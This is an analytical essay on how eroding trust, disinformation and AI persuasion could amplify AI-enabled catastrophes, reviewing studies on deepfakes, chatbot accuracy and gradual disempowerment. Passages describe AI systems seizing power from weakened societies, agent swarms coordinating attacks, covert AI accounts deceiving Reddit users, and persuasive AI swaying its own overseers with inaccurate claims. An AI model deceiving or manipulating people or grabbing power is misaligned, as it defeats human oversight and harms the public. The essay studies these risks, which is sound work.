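The United States has lost nearly 40% of its local newspapers since 2005, according to the 2025 count by Northwestern University's Medill journalism school, and 213 counties have no local news source. In an emergency, local reporters tell people which roads are open and where to get tested. Their reports also inform the authorities, because some disease-tracking systems scan the news for unusual clusters of illness. Pengjie Gao, Chang Lee and Dermot Murphy found that American local governments paid more to borrow after their newspaper closed, probably because lenders expected less scrutiny of how officials spent the money. There is less direct evidence on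 how closures affect emergencies.

Information failed to reach people during Canada's wildfires in August 2023. About 20,000 residents had to leave Yellowknife while Meta was blocking all news links on Facebook and Instagram in the country, in response to a new law that would have made it pay publishers for them. Meta said people could still use official pages and its safety tools. Residents shared news as screenshots instead of links, but screenshots are easier to fake and harder to update.

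Platforms have also retreated from moderating what people post. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its American fact-checking programme and instead let users write corrective notes, as X does. Mark Zuckerberg said that fact-checkers had been too politically biased and that moderators had removed too many harmless posts. Such errors do reduce trust, and notes that people of different politics agree on may persuade more readers. But in 2024 Yuwei Chuai and colleagues found that X's notes had not significantly reduced engagement with misleading posts, probably because the notes appeared after the posts had already done most of their spreading.

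Researchers can see less of what spreads on social media than they once could. X ended free access to its data in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that showed which posts were spreading, in August 2024. Meta said CrowdTangle gave an incomplete picture and offered approved researchers a replacement. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. If a health agency can't see which rumours are spreading during an outbreak, it has to guess which ones to answer.

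### A warning that nobody can verify

Seger illustrates the problem of disbelief with a thought experiment. You receive a text message warning of a high risk of a nuclear strike on the nearest major city. The news has reported tension between nuclear powers for months, and people on social media seem terrified. But you know many of them may be bots, and your first thought is that the message could easily be fake.

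Whether to act on a warning depends on how disruptive acting would be as well as the chance that the warning is real. If ignoring a real warning is 1,000 times as bad as spending an hour in a cellar for nothing, it makes sense to go to the cellar when there is more than about one chance in 1,000 that the warning is real. Even a person surrounded by fake warnings should probably go. If the advice is instead to abandon home and job for a month, and ignoring a real warning is only 20 times as bad as leaving for nothing, the warning would need to be at least 5% likely to be real. Doubt therefore does the most to undermine demanding advice, such as a long quarantine.

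Proving who sent a message would only partly solve the problem, because an authentic message can still be false. On 13 January 2018, Hawaii's emergency agency mistakenly sent every phone in the state a warning of an incoming missile, and it took 38 minutes to send a correction the same way.

Believing warnings too easily is also dangerous. Seger describes a panic at London's Oxford Circus in 2017, when two men shouting on an underground platform set off a stampede and false reports of gunshots spread on Twitter. She points out that a deliberate campaign could cause much more harm than this unplanned panic.

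### A bank run in seven steps

Demos's 2026 report *Epistemic Security for Crisis Resilience* applies this kind of thinking to whole crises. Experts at its workshops mapped how citizens, attackers, platforms, companies and government would affect each other in each invented crisis, then looked for places to intervene. According to distillations/constellations' *dinner parties and information ecosystems* (2026), a similar exercise in 2018 involved an imagined pandemic in which people disputed the disease's origin.

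Seger describes the bank run in the most detail:

1. Hostile states spend months spreading exaggerated but plausible stories about weak British banks.
2. Investigators uncover small but real thefts from bank accounts.
3. Trolls present the thefts as proof of a cover-up, so official reassurances stop working.
4. Panic spreads through messaging apps and deepfakes of trusted financial figures.
5. Customers move their money all at once.
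6. Banking apps slow down and fail, which looks like further proof.
7. One bank needs emergency help from the Treasury, and people take this as confirmation that the system is collapsing.

Several elements of a bank run set off by deepfakes have already occurred separately. Seger notes that only 43% of Britons consider their government trustworthy, and that a deepfake of Martin Lewis, a well-known money adviser, persuaded one person to put £76,000 into a fund that did not exist. Bank runs can also be very fast. In March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank in California withdrew $42 billion, about a quarter of its deposits, in a single day. But the bank had made large losses, so its customers were reacting to a real weakness.

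The scenario is frightening because a bank run can make a false rumour come true. A bank lends out most of its deposits, so even a sound one may fail if enough customers want their money on the same day. Deposit insurance would slow the run, since Britain guarantees up to £120,000 per person at each bank. But insurance does not keep a bank's app working, and companies often hold far more than the limit.

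The report recommends action in seven areas: local news, media literacy, proof of where content comes from, cybersecurity, AI risk management, crisis rules for online platforms, and government planning. Together these actions would address all seven steps, but Seger acknowledges that each is a huge undertaking. Cybersecurity looks like one of the better choices for this scenario, because preventing the thefts and keeping the apps running would remove the two pieces of real evidence the rumours depend on.

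### The liar's dividend

The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage liars gain when they can dismiss real evidence as fake. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats this as a matter of inference, in which people find such a denial more credible the more common they believe fakes to be.

In a hypothetical set of 100 recordings of politicians saying something shameful, the politicians deny all the fake ones and half the real ones.

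| What the public believes | Fakes denied | Real recordings denied | Chance that a denied recording is fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of the 100 are fake | 4 | 48 | 8% |
| 40 of the 100 are fake | 40 | 30 | 57% |

In the second case, a voter who reasons perfectly will side with the politician more often than not. The voter's judgment depends on how common they think fakes are, so warnings about deepfakes can increase the dividend. In two online experiments, telling people about deepfakes made them doubt both real and manipulated videos but did not help them tell the two apart. *Seeing Is Not Believing* (2026), a study of 100 people, similarly found that watching realistic AI videos disrupted their confidence in authentic ones.

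The main test of the liar's dividend was a set of five experiments with about 15,000 Americans. Researchers showed people a real scandal about a politician and randomly varied the politician's response. Brookings' *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes and actual deepfakes* reports that among people who read about the scandal, about 44% opposed the politician when he or she said nothing, compared with 32% to 34% when the politician falsely called the story misinformation. When people saw the scandal on video, the false claim usually did not help the politician. The exception was in November 2022, when politicians who blamed their opponents for a supposed deepfake gained some support. None of the false claims lowered trust in the media.

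Those experiments ended before realistic AI video was common. In *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) repeated the test in early 2024 with real footage of two American politicians slurring their words. The 182 participants were German speakers, mostly students. They rated a politician's leadership at about 4.2 out of 7 after a false claim that the video was a deepfake, and about 3.0 after an apology.

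The comparison exaggerates this large gap, because an apology confirms that the politician was drunk. Only about a sixth of the gap came from people believing that the video was fake. Comparing the claim with silence instead of an apology, as the American experiments did, would have been a fairer test. The evidence for a dividend is therefore good for written reports but rather thin for video.

The ability to dismiss real evidence as fake would matter most to AI-enabled catastrophe after an attack, when investigators accuse someone. A government that released a pathogen could call the laboratory records fabricated, and an AI company could say the same of leaked logs. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) makes a similar point about war crimes trials, where a commander may claim that someone cloned his voice. Even if the claim doesn't convince the judges, it may help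 him because the court may still have to spend time on it.

Better detection tools may not settle public disputes over whether a recording is real. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) studied how people reacted to an AI-made recording of Sudan's army chief apparently ordering soldiers to occupy civilians' homes. Only about 10% of comments discussed whether AI had made it. Most people judged it by who had posted it and whether it fitted their politics.

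### How persuasive is AI?

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which 19 AI models argued with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. Conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a written message from the same model. Tailoring the argument to the person increased persuasion by less than half a percentage point on average. Telling the model to use plenty of facts and evidence increased it much more.

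Many of the extra facts were wrong. When one version of GPT-4o received this instruction, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The falsehoods do not seem to have caused the persuasion, because a model that the researchers told to make things up was no more persuasive. A health agency could therefore probably use such a system to persuade people without lying, but it would have to check the system's claims.

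Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, then compared AI with people who are good at persuasion, in four experiments with 6,923 participants. The first three measured how far a text conversation moved opinions on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat about something unrelated:

| Human persuaders | Points they moved opinion | AI's lead over them |
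|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Champion debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Champion debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI's lead came mostly from speed. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and when the researchers limited it to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Participants were very poor at noticing inaccurate claims. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. AI raised their donations by 21 pence on average, while professional canvassers raised them by about 7 pence.

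However, AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. Participants had also agreed to talk for about 14 minutes, which few voters would do with a stranger's chatbot. The results apply more easily to people who already talk to AI all day, including the officials and auditors who oversee it. Labels may not protect them. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment with more than 1,500 Americans in which labelling a message as AI-made did not make it less persuasive, even though most participants believed the label.

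Deepfakes seem less persuasive than conversation. *Beyond textual disinformation* (Hameleers and van der Meer, 2026) tested false text, AI images and real videos used misleadingly on 982 Americans, and found that pictures did not consistently work better than text. On the war in Ukraine, one of the two issues tested, a real video taken out of context was the most credible. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes a study in which deepfakes damaged politicians' reputations even among viewers who knew they were fake, but the damage largely faded within a week.

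### Coordinated accounts

One operator can now run many AI accounts that hold conversations and appear to agree with each other. This could exploit the habit Seger described of judging a claim by how many people seem to believe it. RMIT's *The Repost #09* (2026) discusses these "swarms" along with Moltbook, a social network where only AI agents post.

The attack on Hugging Face showed that hundreds of agents can coordinate on hacking, but it did not test persuasion. In the closest thing to a field test, University of Zurich researchers secretly ran AI accounts in a Reddit forum for people who want to hear opposing views. They claimed in a draft paper that the accounts changed minds several times as often as people did. After users objected to the deception, the researchers decided not to publish, so other scientists never properly reviewed the result. No one has yet measured how much a swarm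 of AI agents changes what a population believes.

### Errors in chatbots and journals

The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) warns that chatbots are becoming a common way to get political information, and that their users increasingly do not weigh the sources themselves. In 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists from 18 countries check about 3,000 answers that four chatbots gave to news questions. The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers and major inaccuracies in 20%. Newer models may do better, but breaking news will remain difficult because little reliable text about it exists yet.

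Newswav's *Experts urge Ofcom to probe AI’s role in fake news* describes two errors by Grok, the chatbot on X. Grok said in a post with two million views that a real police video of a protest was fake, and it said that a fake image of the December 2025 shooting at Bondi Beach in Sydney was authentic. Chatbots also sometimes link to websites run by foreign influence operations, according to The Soufan Center's *War on Minds* (2026).

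AI is also changing the scientific literature that careful answers depend on. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites an estimate from the International AI Safety Report that up to 8% of peer-reviewed submissions may contain substantial AI-written text. This is not necessarily bad, since many honest scientists use AI to improve their English.

Mass-produced studies are more worrying. Tulsi Suchak and colleagues (2025) found that papers linking one health condition to one factor, using a large American health survey, rose from about four a year between 2014 and 2021 to 190 in roughly the first ten months of 2024. Many analyzed only part of the data without explaining why, which makes chance findings more likely. The researchers suspect that AI helped write the papers but could not prove it. In an outbreak, a flood of such papers about possible treatments could waste reviewers'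 time when they have little to spare.

### The case against alarm

Researchers including Sacha Altay, Hugo Mercier, Felix Simon and Ceren Budak think that fears about misinformation are often exaggerated. Jennifer Allen and colleagues (2020) estimated that fake news made up only 0.15% of what Americans read and watched each day. Nir Grinberg and colleagues (2019) found that 1% of the Twitter users they studied accounted for 80% of exposure to fake news sources during the 2016 election. Most of these users were already strongly partisan, so the stories may have changed few minds.

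Simon, Altay and Mercier argued in 2023 that AI would not make misinformation much worse. People who want false stories can already find more than they can read, so making such stories easier to produce would mostly add ones that nobody sees. They also doubted that personalised messages would be much more persuasive, and experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues support that doubt. But the same experiments found that conversation is considerably more persuasive than a written message, and the argument about oversupply applies poorly to an AI system that people choose to consult.

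Fact-checkers see more AI content than they used to. Meta said AI made up less than 1% of the fact-checked misinformation on its platforms during major elections in 2024. EU DisinfoLab's *Disinfo Update 03/03/2026* (2026) puts AI's share of debunked claims at nearly one in three. The two figures cover different material, and fact-checkers choose what to check, so neither figure shows how much AI content people see or believe.

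The best evidence on vaccines partly supports both sides. Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand (2024) combined experiments with Facebook data from early 2021. They estimated that posts flagged as false reduced Americans' willingness to get a COVID-19 vaccine by only 0.05 percentage points. Unflagged posts that raised doubts about vaccines reduced it by 2.3 points, mainly because far more people saw them. One of the most viewed was an accurate *Chicago Tribune* story about a doctor who died two weeks after getting vaccinated.

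Sceptics are therefore probably right that outright fakes did little harm in that case. But a two-point loss is enough to matter in an outbreak, and no deepfake detector would have prevented it. Removing accurate news stories would be indefensible. The *Tribune* could have done more good by stating in its headline how rare such deaths are.

Allred, Richardson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Decision-Making Amid Information-Based Threats in Sociotechnical Systems* that most studies test whether people can recognise false information, and few measure what people do after seeing it. In one study, people shared 16% of the headlines that they had identified as false. The shortage of studies on behaviour makes it equally hard to demonstrate large effects or rule them out.

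### Are emergencies different?

Most of the sceptics' evidence comes from elections and other slow-moving events. In an emergency, reliable facts may not exist for hours or days. Stockwell (2026) argues in *Riot Starter* that malicious people can exploit these gaps to cause confusion and violence. Horton (2026) reports in *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation* that the Turing Institute's security centre, where Stockwell works, identified at least 15 major crises since July 2024 in which AI-driven information threats played a role.

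That count shows that people use AI this way, but not how much difference it makes. The riots that followed the Southport attack show why the difference is hard to measure. After three girls were killed on 29 July 2024, the police did not at first name the 17-year-old suspect, and people online spread a false name and claimed that he was an asylum seeker. Riots began the next day. On 1 August a judge allowed the press to name him, but some of the worst riots came after that. The rumour probably helped start the violence, but the rioters evidently had other grievances, which naming the suspect did not resolve.

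Emergencies also differ from elections because a small minority can do great harm. A few hundred people can riot, and a bank can fail even if most of its customers leave their money in it. Low average exposure to false information is therefore less reassuring in an emergency than in an election, where a party usually needs to change many thousands of votes. Persuasion fades over months, but a bank run can be over in a day, so the fading offers little protection.

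People are selective about what they believe in a crisis. Altay and colleagues found that people in several countries turned to trustworthy news outlets in early 2020, and sociologists who study disasters have long found that mass panic is rare. This suggests that official sources start with an advantage and lose it mainly when they have nothing to say or have said something false.

On this evidence, emergencies are probably more vulnerable to false information than ordinary politics, mostly because there is an initial period without reliable information. An agency can shorten that period by publishing quickly and saying what it does not know. In an outbreak of an engineered virus, it could give useful advice about masks within days. But investigators might need months to discover who made the virus and whether AI helped, and until then the agency would have no answer to publish.

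## When distrust lowers the risk, and how large the effect could be

Distrust can also protect people. Someone who distrusts an AI company may vote for politicians who promise to restrain it, and someone who distrusts a health agency will be slower to follow its advice when it is wrong. The fourth premise fails if benefits like these outweigh the harm distrust does to prevention and response, and the fifth fails if other safeguards make up for that harm.

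### Public fear of AI

In March 2026, 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up from 44% a year earlier, according to Newsmax's *Quinnipiac Poll* (2026). In September, Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% were concerned that AI might threaten human survival and that 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies.

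AI also entered the top ten of Chapman University's annual list of American fears for the first time. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* reports that AI's harm to the political process ranked third and its harm to the economy seventh, while corrupt officials ranked first, as they do every year. New survey questions may partly explain AI's rise, since Chapman University's *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 11* (2025) seems to have covered AI only as a threat to jobs, which worried 49% of respondents.

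Most Americans also want the government to act. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 66% want more regulation, up six points since December 2025. Navigator is a progressive polling project, but in a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 65% similarly said the government had done too little (described in The Brighter Side of News' *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI*). Even among people who expected AI's effects to be very positive, 43% agreed.

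Fear lowers the risk only if it changes what companies do, and there is less evidence of that. Congress has passed no general AI law, although California and some other states have acted. Voters' priorities may be part of the reason. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that very few Americans want to stop AI completely and that most want their country to develop it faster than China does. A politician can satisfy the wish for faster development by not regulating AI companies. Navigator's respondents also ranked AI below inflation and the economy. CBS News' *most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) found that two-thirds of Americans doubt that government policy will make sure AI is used appropriately, and people with such doubts may push less for the government to act.

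Distrust hasn't kept people from using AI either. In the March poll, only 21% said they could trust its answers most or almost all of the time, yet 51% used it to research topics, up from 37% a year earlier.

Vague fear of AI might even help AI companies. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) argues that the companies stir up much of the panic themselves, because it distracts people from existing harms and gives them more influence over regulation. This is plausible where a company asks to write its own rules. It fits the surveys less well, since the 86% who support independent standards want something that would reduce the companies' influence.

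### Distrust of companies and distrust of scientists

The people who most want AI regulated are generally not the people who distrust science. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that 64% of respondents to a survey by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC said AI was developing too fast. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say so, and YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found a similar gap. The table shows these results alongside the Pew figures on confidence in scientists.

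| | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Want more regulation of AI (Navigator) | 74% | 56% | 61% |
| Government has done too little (Annenberg) | 77% | 72% | 53% |
| AI's risks are "very serious" (YouGov) | 53% | 45% | 29% |
| AI is developing too fast (AP-NORC) | about 75% | – | about 50% |
| Confident in scientists (Pew, 2025) | 90% | – | 65% |

Republicans are less keen on regulation than Democrats in all four AI surveys, the opposite of what we would expect if distrust of scientists led people to demand it. Part of the gap may come from who is president, since that gives Democrats an extra reason to criticize the government's record. Even so, the table doesn't support the idea that losing faith in science makes a country more careful with AI.

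The two kinds of distrust are partly linked. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of studies from several countries, reports that where people have little trust in national institutions, they also tend to be sceptical of AI systems. A general loss of trust could therefore make people warier of AI and less willing to follow a quarantine. But a country could have the useful distrust without the harmful kind if its citizens believed the scientists who test AI more than the companies that sell it.

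### When the authority is wrong

For decades, doctors and popular baby books told parents to put infants to sleep on their fronts. In 2005 Ruth Gilbert and colleagues concluded that a proper review of the evidence would have revealed the danger by about 1970. They estimated that acting on that evidence then might have prevented more than 10,000 infant deaths in Britain and at least 50,000 across Europe, the United States and Australasia. Parents who ignored the experts would have protected their children. But deaths fell steeply after campaigns in the early 1990s told parents to put infants to sleep on their backs, and those campaigns worked because most parents still followed expert advice.

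Trust increases the effect of advice whether or not the advice is right. Algan and colleagues found that during COVID-19, people who trusted the American and Brazilian governments were less likely to follow scientists' recommendations, so more trust in those governments would probably have made things worse.

Mistaken reassurance is especially dangerous with AI. Suppose that releasing a dangerous model is 99 times as bad as delaying a safe one. A government should then accept an institute's assurance that a model is safe only if the chance that the institute is wrong is below 1%. A warning from the same institute deserves attention even if such warnings are usually wrong, because delay does much less harm. A public that doubts all reassurance but heeds most warnings would therefore be acting sensibly, though the same attitude towards a well-tested vaccine would lead to deaths.

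### One authority or several

When everyone relies on a single trusted body, its mistakes can also affect everyone at once. In February 2020 the CDC sent laboratories across the United States a COVID-19 test with a faulty component. Federal rules made it hard for hospitals and universities to use their own tests until the end of the month, so the country could test very few people while the virus spread. South Korea had let several companies develop tests, so one bad design would have done much less damage there.

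Suppose a body that tests AI models misses 10% of the dangerous ones and wrongly stops 10% of the safe ones. Three such bodies could do better, depending on the rule for combining their results:

| Who decides | Dangerous models missed | Safe models wrongly stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One body | 10% | 10% |
| Three bodies, any of which can stop a release | 0.1% | 27% |
| Three bodies, two of which must agree | 2.8% | 2.8% |

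These figures assume the bodies make their mistakes independently. If half of each body's misses came from a blind spot all three shared, such as a test they had all copied, the two-out-of-three rule would miss about 5.8% of dangerous models instead of 2.8%.

AI may make shared blind spots more common. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a March 2026 working draft by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, warns of an "epistemic monoculture" in which many institutions depend on the same few models. If three regulators all used one company's model to read the evidence, their conclusions might be closer to one opinion than to three independent ones.

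Disagreement among experts can also be a protection. In Stanford Existential Risks Initiative's *Navigating the Complexities of Existential Risk*, Dan Zimmer describes it as an inoculation against groupthink among people who study threats to humanity. It is useful when experts can argue over a question for months, such as how to test a model, but it can do harm during an evacuation, because residents who hear three different instructions may follow none. The effect of distrust also depends on whom people turn to instead. An American who stops believing the CDC and listens to the American Academy of Pediatrics still gets competent advice.

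### How far the hazard would have to fall

The invented numbers used earlier show how much good distrust would have to do. The yearly risk began at 0.05%, and rose to 0.1125% when the chances that prevention and response fail each went up by half. Suppose now that the same distrust also halves the hazard, because frightened governments restrict the most dangerous systems:

0.5% × 0.30 × 0.375 = 0.05625%

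The risk is now almost back where it started. To cancel the amplifier entirely, the hazard would have to fall to 1 ÷ 2.25 of its original level, a drop of about 56%. If distrust does less damage, a smaller drop is enough:

| Rise in each failure chance | Risk if the hazard stays the same | Fall in the hazard that cancels it |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.10 times | 9% |
| 20% | 1.44 times | 31% |
| 50% | 2.25 times | 56% |

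The case for the fourth premise therefore depends heavily on how much falling trust raises the chances of failure. If it raises them by only a twentieth, a single useful law prompted by public suspicion might outweigh the effect.

A law that only delays dangerous systems has a more limited effect. If a hazard of 1% a year begins five years late, the total risk over 20 years falls by about a quarter. That would cancel a rise of about 15% in the chance of each failure, or a larger rise if people used the extra years to improve their defences.

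Distrust may raise the risk in some places and lower it in others. Few people in Togo have a lot of trust in science, and their doubts could hamper a vaccination campaign there but will not slow an AI company in California. The United States is home to most of the leading AI developers, so public suspicion there has the best chance of reducing the risk for everyone. Even then, if American companies accounted for 60% of the risk, American rules would have to remove 93% of their share to cut the total by 56%.

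The fourth premise is therefore probably true for most countries, because they are harmed by weak institutions at home and have little control over the hazard. It could be true or false for the United States, where the surveys suggest that the useful distrust is distrust of companies and has little to do with doubts about science.

### What other safeguards can replace

Several substitutes have already worked. A judge restored the previous childhood vaccine schedule, a nonprofit revived the list of costly weather disasters, and Hugging Face discovered the attack on its systems before OpenAI did.

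But none of these bodies had the full powers of the institution it stood in for. Substitutes seem fairly good at preserving and criticising information, but much worse at collecting information that somebody would rather not provide, or at paying for the measures that the information shows are needed.

Imperfect substitutes can still reduce the damage. Suppose they catch 40% of the extra failures in the invented example. The chance that prevention fails then rises to 26% instead of 30%, and the chance that response fails to 32.5% instead of 37.5%. The yearly risk is 0.0845%, which is 1.69 times the original level instead of 2.25 times. The fifth premise still holds, since the risk remains well above its original level, but anyone who ignores the substitutes will overestimate the increase.

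### Would trust be enough?

A sceptic can accept everything so far and still think that competition and unsolved technical problems, rather than scientific institutions, determine the risk. Companies and countries would compete to build powerful AI even if everyone believed the scientists. No one yet knows how to guarantee that a very capable system will do what its designers intend, and trusting researchers does not help much with a problem they have not solved.

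This objection could be strong if most of the risk doesn't depend on institutions. Suppose that prevention fails 20% of the time, and that competition and technical problems would cause 18 of those 20 percentage points even with perfect institutions. If the other two points, which do depend on institutions, rose by half, prevention would fail 21% of the time, a barely noticeable increase.

The usual reply is that countries can end a race only by agreement, and that an agreement needs facts its members accept. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that any restraint on AI would have to be global and verifiable, because states will probably agree to lengthy restraint only if they are confident their rivals are complying. It gives the example of the United States and the Soviet Union, which accepted invasive monitoring of nuclear sites although they deeply distrusted each other.

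The history of nuclear testing supports this reply, because the agreement covered roughly the tests that both sides could measure. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory with its own instruments. They left out underground tests, mainly because they could not agree how many inspections they would need to tell an explosion from an earthquake.

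But the Soviet Union and the United States needed instruments and inspectors that both governments accepted, not public trust in either country's scientists. The reply is therefore a good argument for competent technical bodies, but gives little reason to worry about how much the public says it trusts science in opinion polls. It may also be harder to apply to AI, because a data centre training a dangerous model can look much like one storing photographs.

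Accepting the facts is also not enough by itself. Nearly every government has endorsed the findings of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, yet carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are more than 50% higher than in 1990. Governments acted much faster to protect the ozone layer, partly because industry soon had affordable substitutes for the chemicals that damaged it. Giving up a lead in AI looks more like giving up coal than like replacing those chemicals. *The Closing Window* predicts that AI companies will lobby against restraint, possibly using their own persuasive AI systems.

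The objection is therefore partly right, because better institutions might do little to prevent a catastrophe while the race continues. But it applies much less to the emergency route, because rivalry between AI companies does not stop a city from finding an outbreak early or its residents from staying at home.

### AI as a cause of the weakness

The calculations so far treat the hazard and the institutions as separate. Some researchers think AI will also weaken the institutions, leaving them less able to deal with the danger as it grows.

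Bales (2025) claims in *A polycrisis threat model for AI* that AI will cause many kinds of harm, including cyberattacks, disinformation, wider access to biological weapons, accidents, unemployment and concentrated wealth. Bales also claims that these harms will interact, making them much worse than the sum of their separate effects, and that the combined harm could be large enough to destroy humanity's long-term potential.

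The second claim is the one that concerns institutions. Bales, a philosopher at Oxford, describes four ways in which AI could leave a society less able to solve its problems:

- Unemployment and inequality could cause unrest and weaken the state.
- Repeated emergencies could exhaust governments and the public, much as COVID-19 left Britain's health system with little capacity to spare.
- Rich people could buy protection from the harm and lose interest in preventing it.
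- Disinformation could make it harder for people to agree on what is happening.

He then gives three ways this could lead to catastrophe. A few people or countries could gain lasting control of everyone else. Society could hand so many decisions to competing AI systems that nobody can steer society any more. Or AI systems could seize power from a society too disorganised to resist. In a footnote, he adds that a weakened society would also be more exposed to other disasters, such as pandemics, which is the amplifier claim stated directly.

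Bales also mentions feedback loops, in which harm weakens a society and the weakness leads to further harm. The total damage depends on how quickly the loop fades, which nobody knows in the case of AI. If each round of damage causes another round half as large, the total is 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on, or twice the first round. If each round is 90% as large as the last, the total is ten times the first. If the rounds do not shrink, the damage grows without limit.

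Bales concludes only that such a catastrophe is plausible enough to deserve more study, not that it is likely. The last claim in his argument is the weakest, and he calls any argument for it speculative, but it is not needed to argue that AI could enable a catastrophe from which humanity recovers. For that smaller claim, the interactions matter most, and they could also lower the risk. Bales notes that dramatic accidents might lead to careful regulation, and that a crisis might make people warier of AI. He sets the first possibility aside because he is exploring how things could go badly, and he doubts that the second would leave society better off overall. These choices are reasonable for a paper about the worst case, but they mean that the paper cannot show whether the interactions make things worse on balance.

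Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe smaller mechanisms that would be easier to test, including congestion. When an agency asks the public to comment on a proposed rule, officials tend to treat a long, well-argued letter as a sign that the writer knows and cares about the subject. AI lets anyone send such a letter in seconds, so an agency could receive a million of them, all legal and polite, and learn very little. They warn in their draft that a society whose institutions have been weakened in this way loses its ability to coordinate against catastrophic risks. Researchers could test whether the letters weaken institutions by measuring how long agencies take to make rules before and after the letters arrive.

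### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a slower process that needs no attack, accident or plot. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, governments and cultures mostly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People influence them deliberately, for example by voting and shopping, and also simply by being needed as workers, taxpayers and soldiers.
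3. If AI does the work instead, people lose much of both kinds of influence.
4. Where these systems already reward harmful behaviour, AI will pursue the rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect each other, so a company that grows rich from AI can use its money to change the law.
6. People could end up unable to influence anything important, possibly even their own survival.

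Their best evidence for the third step comes from states that depend on oil revenue. A government that gets its money from oil does not need its citizens' taxes, and it can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. A government funded by taxes on AI companies might likewise have little reason to listen to voters.

Kulveit and colleagues also explain why the obvious remedies could backfire. If a government taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, for example, the problem would move from the economy to politics. People could afford to live, but they would rely on the state for their money, and the state would no longer depend on them.

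Their conclusion is much stronger than Bales's. They write that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process, that making individual AI systems obey their designers would not be enough, and that the outcome could plausibly include human extinction.

The weakest step in the argument for gradual disempowerment is probably the one from people being unnecessary to their being powerless. Retired people do little paid work, yet politicians in most democracies are afraid to cut their pensions. Norway earns a great deal from oil and is still one of the world's most democratic countries. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners live among workers and that Norway was a democracy long before it found oil. But the reply about Norway suggests that strong courts, parties and newspapers can protect people after the state stops needing their taxes. If so, gradual disempowerment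 is most dangerous where institutions are already weak, and repairing them would be at least part of a plan to prevent it.

The theory also requires AI to replace people almost everywhere. Workers' share of American income has stayed at around 60% for over a century, as Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge, despite several technologies that people expected to make workers redundant. They argue that AI is different because it could do the new jobs as well as the old ones. They may be right, and a sustained fall in workers' share of income would be an early sign that they are.

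### Should epistemic security take priority?

Money and talent for reducing catastrophic risk are limited, so work on shared knowledge takes some of both away from vaccines and from making AI controllable. Seger argued in 2023 that epistemic security should be a priority among catastrophic risks because societies need more of it as crises become more demanding. According to the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, whose conference published her paper, she describes a secure society as one where good information is accessible, false information does not swamp it, and people can tell the two apart.

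Trond Arne Undheim, one of the organisers, calls investment in epistemic security a "fix all" strategy because it would help with any calamity. This is the best argument for such investment. Suppose one project halves the risk from a single hazard that accounts for a tenth of the total risk, so the total falls by 5%. Another project makes the response to every hazard 10% less likely to fail, and the total falls by 10%. The second project reduces total risk more, even though its effect on any one hazard is much smaller.

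The case for better information depends on the 10% estimate. If better information reduced response failures by only 2%, the specific project would be more than twice as useful. A laboratory can show whether a new vaccine works, but no comparable test exists for a campaign to improve a nation's judgement.

Others have since made a similar case with more recent examples. jsteinhardt (2026), in *cognitive security as an ai safety cause area*, describes how scammers impersonated the finance chief and other staff of the engineering company Arup on a video call and persuaded an employee to send them $25.6 million. A company can prevent most thefts of this kind by telling staff to phone back before they pay, so such cases are weak evidence about whether a whole society is losing the ability to tell what is true.

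Critics worry more about the word "security". Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, object that researchers who study existential risk want to secure humanity against an ever longer list of dangers, citing Seger's earlier work on the spread of knowledge as an example. They warn that this approach can lead to pervasive surveillance. The concern is fair, since a ministry with the power to protect citizens from false claims could use it for political control, by suppressing true claims that embarrass the minister. The objection is weaker against much of what Seger recommends, such as local news and secure banking systems, because these would not let anyone decide what is true.

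### How large is the effect?

No one has measured how much distrust or political interference changes the risk of an AI-enabled catastrophe. No such catastrophe has happened, so there are no cases to compare. Any estimate of the effect, including zero, is therefore a guess, and every percentage in the formula here is invented.

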